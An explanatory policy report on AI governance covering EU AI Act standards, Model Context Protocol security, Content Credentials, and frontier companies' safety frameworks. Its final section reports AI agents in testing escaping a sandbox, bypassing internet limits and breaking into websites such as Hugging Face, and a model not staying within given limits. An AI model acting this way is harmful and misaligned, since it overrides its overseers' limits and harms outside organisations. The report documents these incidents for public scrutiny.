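| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, with legal effect since 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft of May 2026, issued for public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date; publication listed for 30 May 2027 |
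| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date; publication listed for 12 January 2027 |

JTC 21 is also working on datasets, bias, accuracy and robustness. According to a fact sheet on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the committee has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. The published ones include reports on environmental sustainability and a standard for the competence of professional AI ethicists, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the Act the committee has covered.

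The duties for high-risk AI in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 8 July, the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published as Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law's preamble attributes the delay to late standards, the absence of common specifications and guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities.

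A system on the market before the new date that applies to it stays exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly, and so do further copies of the same model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without meeting Article 9. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Act's duties did not legally depend on the standards. Providers could have worked out how to meet Article 9 without them, and regulators could have judged the results. Lawmakers feared, with some reason, that this would be expensive and that authorities in 27 countries would interpret the same words differently. As a result, a private committee's schedule helped determine when the law took effect. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would have made this link part of the law. The duties would have started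 once the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the two new dates. Parliament and the member states kept only the dates.

This dependence also creates a poor incentive, because the companies that will bear the duties supply many of the experts and gain time if the drafting runs late. A company can slow the work without deliberately stalling, by declining to send more people. Common specifications were supposed to reduce this risk as a fallback, but they put no pressure on anyone if the Commission does not prepare them. Preparing them in 2025 would have been hard, because the officials who could have written them were also reviewing JTC 21's drafts.

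The new timetable is also tight. The Commission's citation of EN 18286 took effect three months after its adoption. If the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight appears on 30 May 2027 and its assessment also takes three months, companies will have about three months to apply it. The Omnibus also obliges the Commission to request further standards that would let manufacturers meet the AI Act and existing product law together. These are supposed to build on the AI Act standards already cited in the Official Journal, so delays to the AI Act standards will delay them too. The Commission has since proposed cutting the average time to write a standard from six years to four, with clearer deadlines and rules on when it may use common specifications. At that pace, standards requested in May 2023 would have arrived in 2027.

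### Who sits on the committee, and who decides about rights

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public has a right to know whom the experts work for. The committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, and the Commission says it holds no official statistics. A questionnaire sent out in March 2025 by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness suggested that more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities and academia or were independent. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, published in January 2025, more than half came from companies and consultancies.

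The difference may come partly from how each side classified self-employed consultants, who can call themselves independent while working for industry clients. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without a public list of employers and clients. A headcount is also an imperfect measure of influence, since a company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years.

Groups that speak for the public have a real part in the work, but they cannot vote because only the national bodies can. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and an association of small firms leads the working group on risk and quality management. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. It took part in writing EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards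 work.

The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude every company that sells AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the work needs. That is a good argument against barring people with an interest, but a much weaker one against publishing their affiliations, which would exclude nobody. On publishing affiliations, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

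A more basic objection is that a technical committee should not decide questions about rights. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the real rule-making under the Act would probably happen in standards bodies. The draft standard on risk management takes part of its vocabulary from a standard for medical devices, and it treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That definition works well for an overdose but fits discrimination less well, because a court asks whether unequal treatment had a legitimate aim and was proportionate, and a rejected applicant has a claim even if such cases are rare. The draft has an annex on fundamental rights, including how to set criteria for interfering with them, but the annex is only guidance.

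The Commission responds that elected lawmakers set the requirements, standards only fill in the detail, and the Commission checks each standard before citing it. Article 41 also lets it replace a standard that neglects fundamental rights. So far JTC 21 has mostly left the hard questions to providers, who have a commercial interest in the answers. A public authority could instead set numerical limits for particular uses, which would be crude but which officials would have to defend in public. American regulators did this for hiring in 1978, with a rule of thumb that generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it falls below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate.

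Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the critics' position. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued the supplier of stone that had damaged a new building, and the case depended partly on a European standard for such material. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal cites it, even though a private body wrote it and its use is voluntary. One reason was that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting of these standards. The Commission has since tightened its review of standards and moved the citations to the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation.

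In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. National standards bodies sell these texts, and the Commission refused in order to protect the sellers' commercial interests. The Court ruled that the public interest in free access to the law outweighed those interests. It did not decide whether harmonised standards can be copyrighted, which matters to CEN and CENELEC because they and their members earn money from sales. The Commission's new proposal would put standards written under EU law into free public repositories.

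The Commission reads the 2024 ruling narrowly, arguing that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that the right of access therefore covers a text only after it has been cited. On that reading, anyone can now ask for EN 18286 free of charge, but has no such right to the minutes that would show how the committee reached its wording. People can comment during the public enquiry, but by then the experts have made most of the choices. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, sided at least partly with the complainant and asked the Commission to make the drafting of these standards more transparent, though her requests are not binding (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

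## The Model Context Protocol and Content Credentials: standards set by adoption

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it in November 2024, and its main rivals supported it within about a year. No law required them to, and no standards body had voted on the text. Content Credentials, which are signed records of where an image or video came from, are also the work of an industry group, but they have spread much less evenly. MCP helps products work together, while Content Credentials are mainly meant to help viewers recognise fakes.

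### What the protocol does

Before MCP, a company that wanted its chatbot to search a photo archive had to write a connector for that archive, and every other chatbot maker had to write its own. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered one protocol to replace these connectors. The archive's owner runs an MCP server, a program that provides tools in the common format, and any application with an MCP client can use it.

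Suppose a user asks an assistant for pictures of otters. The application requests a list of tools from a picture archive's server. The server lists one tool, called "search", with a short description and the kind of input it accepts, and the application passes this list to the model. The model writes a request to use "search" with the word "otters", which the application sends to the server. The server searches the archive and returns the results, and the model uses them in its answer. The same steps work for a tool that sends an email or deletes a file, so it matters who can reach the server and what the user has approved.

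### How it spread

If ten AI applications each needed a separate connector to 1,000 tools, developers would have to write 10,000 connectors. With a shared protocol such as MCP, they would need only ten clients and 1,000 servers. The protocol also becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it, which economists call a network effect. An AI company that added MCP in 2025 could use every existing server, and a software company that wrote a server could reach every application with a client, so both had reason to adopt it even if they didn't care about the public good.

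OpenAI adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in March 2025 and Google DeepMind did so shortly afterwards, according to Avaya, which sells contact-centre software. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that a new body, the Agentic AI Foundation, would take over the protocol. By then more than 10,000 MCP servers had been published, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP. Huawei and Alibaba included it in the agent platforms they launched in September 2026, according to the commentary *Ungovernable By Definition*.

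The same commentary reports 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software libraries in early 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure above 400 million in July, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise* put it close to half a billion in September. Automated systems download the same library many times, so these figures are better evidence of growth than of the number of users. Tool calls measure use more directly, and ChatGPT users made 98 times as many through MCP in August 2026 as in January.

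The transfer probably made it easier for competitors to rely on the protocol, but it did not open decisions about it to everyone. According to The Stack, the eight top-tier members each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and approval of new projects. Anthropic said that the protocol's maintainers would continue to run it as before. The members on the launch list were all companies or commercial projects, not consumer groups or governments. Outsiders can propose changes directly, which is simpler than joining ISO/IEC through a national body, but changes do not require their agreement.

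### Security in the protocol

The first *Specification* (2024) of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) required applications to obtain the user's explicit consent before using any tool or sharing the user's data with a server. But it also stated that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so consent depended on how each company designed its application.

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) left authentication (checking who is connecting) and authorization (deciding what they may do) out of the core specification, and developers could devise their own. The omission made some sense at the time because the protocol was originally designed for one application talking to a server on the same computer (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*), whereas a server on the internet is open to strangers.

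The maintainers filled the gap in stages, mostly with OAuth, a method that lets an application use someone's account without learning the password. The user logs in and approves the request, and the application receives an access token that gives it limited access to the account. The table draws on the Model Context Protocol changelogs of March and June 2025, the protocol's 2026 release notes and a timeline in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

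| Version | Main security change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; developers could agree their own login method | |
| March 2025 | A login and permission system based on OAuth, and labels for tools that can destroy data | Online servers had no common way to check users |
| June 2025 | Applications must name the server for which they want a token | A malicious server could obtain access tokens |
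| November 2025 | A preferred way for applications to identify themselves | Servers often had to accept applications they knew nothing about |
| July 2026 | Applications must check which login service sent a reply | An attacker could exploit confusion between login services |

Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026) stress in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* that the tool labels are only hints. Each server's developer writes them, so a dishonest developer can label a file-deleting tool as read-only.

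The current version of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorization optional. A server that uses it must meet strict requirements, such as rejecting tokens meant for other servers, but a server with no login also conforms. This is defensible for an archive of public photographs, which doesn't need a login. However, the protocol leaves that decision to the developer even when the server exposes a customer database.

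Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live servers on the internet, and about 41 per cent of them let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations that held nothing sensitive, so the percentage overstates the danger, but one had accidentally exposed more than 5,000 customer records. The team could fully test only 119 of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, and found at least one flaw in every one. The rate may be lower among the servers they could not fully test.

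Hosting companies may do more for security than the wording of the specification does. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 179 servers from public registries. Cloudflare alone hosted 85.5 per cent of the servers that responded. Of the servers on commercial hosting platforms, 94.6 per cent required an OAuth login, which the platform enforced before a request reached the server. This may simply be because careful developers prefer such platforms, but a platform that handles the login also spares developers most of the work.

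Outside checks on MCP servers are weak. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 listed servers. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, catalogued almost forty threats and noted that data leaks had already occurred. The Agentic AI Foundation's first certificate, announced in September 2026, goes to engineers who pass a multiple-choice exam and does not cover servers. The protocol's maintainers now require a matching test before a change to the standard becomes final, and they score the official libraries on these tests. But the tests measure whether software follows the protocol, which permits servers that require no login.

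David Soria Parra, one of the protocol's two creators, told a conference in September 2026 that authentication and authorization remained a priority for the next 12 months, ITmedia reported in *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*. He was concerned with agents that work unsupervised for long periods, where a server must identify whom an agent is acting for.

### American work on agent standards

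The US government took up agent standards after much of the industry had already chosen MCP. In February 2026 CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three aims as industry-led standards with American leadership in international bodies, community-developed open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST argued that the market could fragment and adoption could stall without confidence in agents and their ability to work with other systems.

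An article in the National Law Review linked the second aim to MCP and interpreted it as a bet that American-led protocols would give American companies influence over agents worldwide. The Chinese launches only partly support this view. Huawei uses the protocol but runs its agents on its own chips and software, so adoption gives American companies little say over the rest of its system.

NIST has also published a draft concept paper on how to identify AI agents and control what they may do. The paper lists MCP among five standards under evaluation, according to *NIST Evaluates MCP for AI Agent Identity Governance* (Dumbris, 2026). If guidance follows, federal agencies could make it a condition of purchase, and their suppliers would then be contractually required to use a login, which is now optional.

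### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the specification for Content Credentials. It drew on an Adobe initiative and a joint project of the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Leica sold the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023. Adobe includes them in its editing software, and image generators attach them to their output.

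Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flood. The camera calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the picture. It places the hash in a record called a manifest, along with details such as the time and the device, and signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate in the file identifies the key's owner. If an editor later crops the picture, the editing software can add its own signed entry. An image generator follows the same steps, but its manifest records that AI made the picture.

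A website or browser checks the file by recalculating the hash and comparing it with the one in the manifest. It then verifies the signature against a list of trusted certificates, a step that *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes. A valid result shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the parts of the file the hash covers. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the specification because the hash can skip parts of a file, where changes would go undetected. A signature also cannot prove that the scene was real, since the camera will sign a picture of a staged event.

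The record is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and most platforms drop it when they process an upload. The flood picture then looks like any picture that never had credentials. Someone spreading a fake can remove its record in the same way, and has no disadvantage in doing so unless viewers treat a missing record as suspicious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that such suspicion would work only if genuine pictures carried records too and platforms everywhere preserved them. A watermark, an invisible pattern in the picture itself, is harder to remove and can point to a stored copy of the credentials, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026).

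### What platforms do with the record

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested whether Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI-generated content. They uploaded output from ten popular AI tools with its standard provenance signals intact, and the platforms labelled only 61 per cent of it. This was the easiest case, because nobody had tried to hide the content's origin. The platforms also commonly removed the signals, so anyone who downloaded the content could no longer check it. In a separate set of 500 real posts, experts identified deepfakes on subjects such as elections and public health, and the platforms had labelled only a third of those deepfakes. The study has not yet been peer-reviewed.

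An earlier test in 2026 by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, found that YouTube labelled about half of the AI uploads, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14 per cent. The two tests used different tools and platforms, so the higher overall figure in the later one is not good evidence of improvement. Google and Meta, which own YouTube and Instagram, joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, but joining evidently did not oblige them to label everything that carried a signal.

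Several laws now create demand for such records. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark output in a machine-readable form, with four more months for systems already on the market. The Act's preamble mentions metadata and watermarks as possible methods, so Content Credentials can help providers comply, but they may use something else. The Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but exempts private individuals acting in a personal capacity, who probably post many of them.

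The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels among the measures the largest platforms could take against systemic risks, but it does not directly require them. A 2025 California law goes further. As enacted, it requires large platforms from 2027 to detect provenance data that meets widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, and it forbids them from knowingly removing such data. It does not name C2PA, but Content Credentials are the obvious candidate. China has required labels, including hidden ones in a file's metadata, since September 2025 under its own national standard.

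### Why safety features spread more slowly

A company that adopts MCP benefits immediately, while much of the benefit of requiring a login on its server goes to the customers whose records could otherwise leak. The company has some reason to care, since a leak is embarrassing and may lead to lawsuits. But a server that formats its messages wrongly fails at once, so its developer fixes it, whereas a server without a login works normally and is often easier for everyone to use. The omission may go unnoticed until someone takes the data.

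Content Credentials do have a network effect, because a signature is more useful when more platforms check it. But adoption is hard to start, because a camera maker gains little from signing pictures if few platforms show the credentials, and a platform gains little from showing credentials that few pictures carry. Even if everyone took part, most of the benefit would go to viewers, and platforms might lose engagement. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which posts with an AI label attracted less of it.

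Companies that control access can overcome this by making safety a condition of working with them. Web encryption is a good precedent. Many website owners saw little reason to encrypt ordinary pages until browsers began to warn visitors about unencrypted ones. In 2018 Chrome, the most widely used browser, started marking every unencrypted page "not secure", and by then free certificates had made encryption cheap. The makers of the main AI applications could similarly warn users about MCP servers that handle private data without requiring a login, or refuse to connect to them.

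Abandoned MCP servers show why one company acting alone would achieve less. Glow Labs, a security research group, studied sessions in which AI coding agents installed or suggested such servers, including some that Anthropic had published as examples. Four serious flaws in those examples will probably never be fixed, although Glow Labs had seen no attack that used them. Developers and agents have downloaded the abandoned packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow said that the makers of harnesses, the software that runs an agent, could block these servers, but that this "works only if every harness does it". A harness that blocked them alone would protect its own users but give them a reason to move to a rival where their old tools still worked.

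## Company safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A frontier developer that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival that releases a similar one. Even so, twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. These policies set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The format came from one company rather than a standards body. Two rivals copied it, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments asked more companies to do the same.

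### How the practice spread

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt one, publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September that year. The policy centred on if-then commitments. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards before it released the model or trained a more capable one. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what models at those levels would require.

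OpenAI published a similar Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success, since it had hoped to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes one way he encourages this. By his own account, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and after a few such messages the other companies usually take an interest in it. Copying a framework also required little spending at the time, because the expensive safeguards applied only to models that nobody had built yet.

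Those three companies were the only signatories with detailed policies when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Sixteen organisations signed, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI of France, Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme, the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all.

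The thresholds should be clear enough for someone to tell whether a model has crossed them, but each company picks its own. It may also change its approach later if it gives its reasons in public. It need only explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in outside scrutiny. The governments created no secretariat to review the frameworks and no penalty for missing the deadline.

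Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the number of signatories to 20. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's unofficial tally in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven that had published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. xAI met the deadline with a draft, which it finished in August. By December 2025 NVIDIA had published its framework, but METR still listed six companies without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

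Ten of the original sixteen signatories had therefore done roughly what they promised. These ten include most of the American companies at the frontier, so the commitments cover more of the risk than you would expect from the number of companies. But three of the other six are Chinese, several of the six release models that anyone can download and modify, and DeepSeek never signed the commitments.

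### One threshold, from test to safeguard

Anthropic's rule on biological weapons shows how the steps fit together. Under the 2025 version of its policy, a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic's staff could not ethically test this directly, so they used substitutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, they ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of questions about laboratory biology.

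These tests are much better at clearing a model than at proving it dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti on this point. A model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of its quick tests. The company then supported a long trial with real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

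Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, so in May 2025 it treated its new model, Claude Opus 4, as if it had crossed the threshold and activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers now screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block material that could help with weapons. Trusted users, such as some biologists, can get exemptions. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it tightened security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The framework apparently worked here, because the company accepted new restrictions without proof that they were necessary.

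But Anthropic had changed the security rule on 14 May, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the classifiers, and that few employees could steal a model. That argument is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the rule just as it was about to apply, and no outside body had to approve the change.

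### What the frameworks share and where they differ

In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR checks twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards around release, some form of oversight and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine have conditions for stopping a release, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to test hard enough to bring out a model's full abilities. This matters because a weak test can leave a dangerous model below any threshold.

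The table compares six of them on chemical and biological weapons. The Anthropic row describes the policy before its 2026 revision.

| Developer | Example of a threshold | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Pause training of models that are equally or more capable |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to a novice, compared with tools available in 2021 | No release; at a higher, "critical" level, halt development |
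| Google DeepMind | Help to attackers with low to medium resources that adds harm on a severe scale | May proceed if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches that of similar models |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely" enable a listed attack | Stop development if it cannot reduce the risk |
| Microsoft | Meaningful help to someone with a science education | Pause development and deployment |
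| xAI | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions | No release |

The choice of baseline largely determines whether a rival's release can change a company's risk assessment. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, so a rival's release does not make its own model look safer. Meta asks whether its model would uniquely enable an attack, which could stop being true as soon as somebody else releases an equally capable model. If Meta finds that a model has reached its critical level, it pauses to look for other barriers that would stop an attacker. If it finds any, it can add new scenarios to its framework and assess the model again.

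xAI's threshold is the easiest for an outsider to check, but a low answer rate on a fixed set of questions may not hold when a determined user rephrases them. Its rule on honesty is very lenient. It accepts a model for release if the rate of dishonest answers is below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models give false answers under pressure.

The companies also disagree about which dangers belong in a framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set thresholds for cyber capability. Anthropic sets none, and its earlier policy listed cyber capability only as something to watch. Cohere and NVIDIA give much of their attention to harms such as illegal discrimination. At almost every company, the people who run the business make the final decision. OpenAI has a safety advisory group, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release a model and may accept the remaining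 risk.

### Independent gradings

METR's comparison records whether a framework contains an element, not how strict the element is or whether the company follows it. SaferAI, a French non-profit, tried to measure strictness in 2025. It scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Few of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The scores depend on how SaferAI weighted the criteria, and a company could raise its score by writing a better document without changing anything else.

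The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded how far eight developers had carried out the Seoul commitments. It credited some with having put most of their frameworks into practice, but relied on the companies' own answers to a survey. It could not tell how far others had got. In its wider index, outside experts grade each company on many aspects of safety, and none of the eight scored better than a C+ at the end of 2025.

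Direct inspection is more informative. In 2026 METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic allowed this voluntarily, however. Its policy requires outside review of a risk report only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also ask for a review.

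Otherwise, Anthropic mostly evaluates itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of its public goals in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to have an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, and Anthropic made that comparison itself.

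### Late reports and a dropped pledge

The Seoul signatories also said they would publish the capabilities and limits of their models. This is easier than delaying a launch, but some companies still published late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and did not publish a safety report on it for several weeks. xAI took more than a month to publish one for Grok 4 that summer. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. The commitments in effect leave that judgement to the company. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise, but the governments that had announced the commitments imposed no penalty. Uneven disclosure was already common. *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid* (Gupta, 2024) noted that Meta described the training data of its first LLaMA model but not that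 of Llama 2.

The most demanding promise in any of the frameworks was to stop developing or deploying a model that was too dangerous. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy barred it from training or deploying a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive had told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

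The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its existing ASL-3 safeguards stay in the first group. The second group now includes security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, a level that the research organisation RAND calls SL4. Anthropic added a public list of safety goals, which it can miss without breaking a commitment. It also promised a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. These reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Reporting on such models was rare among developers.

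Anthropic withdrew its pledge before any model had forced it to choose between stopping and proceeding without the required safeguards, so it did not break the pledge. It had concluded that the next levels of safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Withdrawing the pledge was more candid than breaking it later, but it means that the pledge never led Anthropic to pause and that the company expected keeping it to become burdensome.

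The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the earlier policy that served as an escape clause. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course for global catastrophe. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, with conditions such as admitting the change publicly and keeping its safeguards stronger than its rival's. Google DeepMind's option to match the security of similar models has a comparable effect.

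### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Between July and the end of November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all reported that their models had taken unplanned or forbidden actions during testing. Some went online and broke into websites, so far without serious consequences, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Later, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images (Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*).

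All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework. Most of the rules in those documents concern the company's decision, after testing, on whether outsiders may use the model. In these cases, however, the test or the training caused the harm, and the victims were organisations that had agreed to neither. Cyber tests are particularly risky because testers have to give the model hacking tools and remove its usual restrictions to learn what it can do. Rules on weight security are mainly meant to prevent theft and do little to contain an agent.

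Some frameworks cover a company's internal use of its models. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at its critical level, and Google DeepMind has thresholds for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The equivalent part of Anthropic's policy covers sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely, and a break-in at one website would fall far short of that. The incidents therefore did not obviously violate the frameworks, because companies had written few rules for this kind of harm.

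The companies responded with the most expensive safety measures they had yet taken. In August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September it suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman later said that this had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage (Infobae, *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia*, 2026). By the start of December OpenAI had not made clear whether the pause was over.

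OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. A company loses sales by withholding a model it has already built, so this is probably the clearest sacrifice of the year. The decision also went beyond OpenAI's written thresholds. The version of its framework that METR compared in 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not whether a model exceeds its instructions.

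On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei called the delays costly and said no incident had prompted the six-week postponement, which Anthropic will extend if its safety work is not far enough along. The company had listed its shares only 11 days earlier, so the delays risked disappointing new investors.

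All of this counts against the view that companies never give anything up for safety. But outsiders cannot verify how much the companies gave up, and circumstances made some of the decisions easier. OpenAI acted after embarrassing incidents, when continuing might have brought further damage and tougher regulation. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), it was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training frees computing power for existing customers, which would have made the pause less of a sacrifice.

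The written frameworks do not explain these decisions well. OpenAI's September pause followed security incidents, and Anthropic's revised policy did not require its delay. A company that pauses at its own discretion can resume whenever it chooses, and its rivals have no way to know when that will be.

### Competition and the cost of breaking a promise

Anthropic justifies the 2026 revision by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others continue, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument in a close race, but every company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make it, and most probably do.

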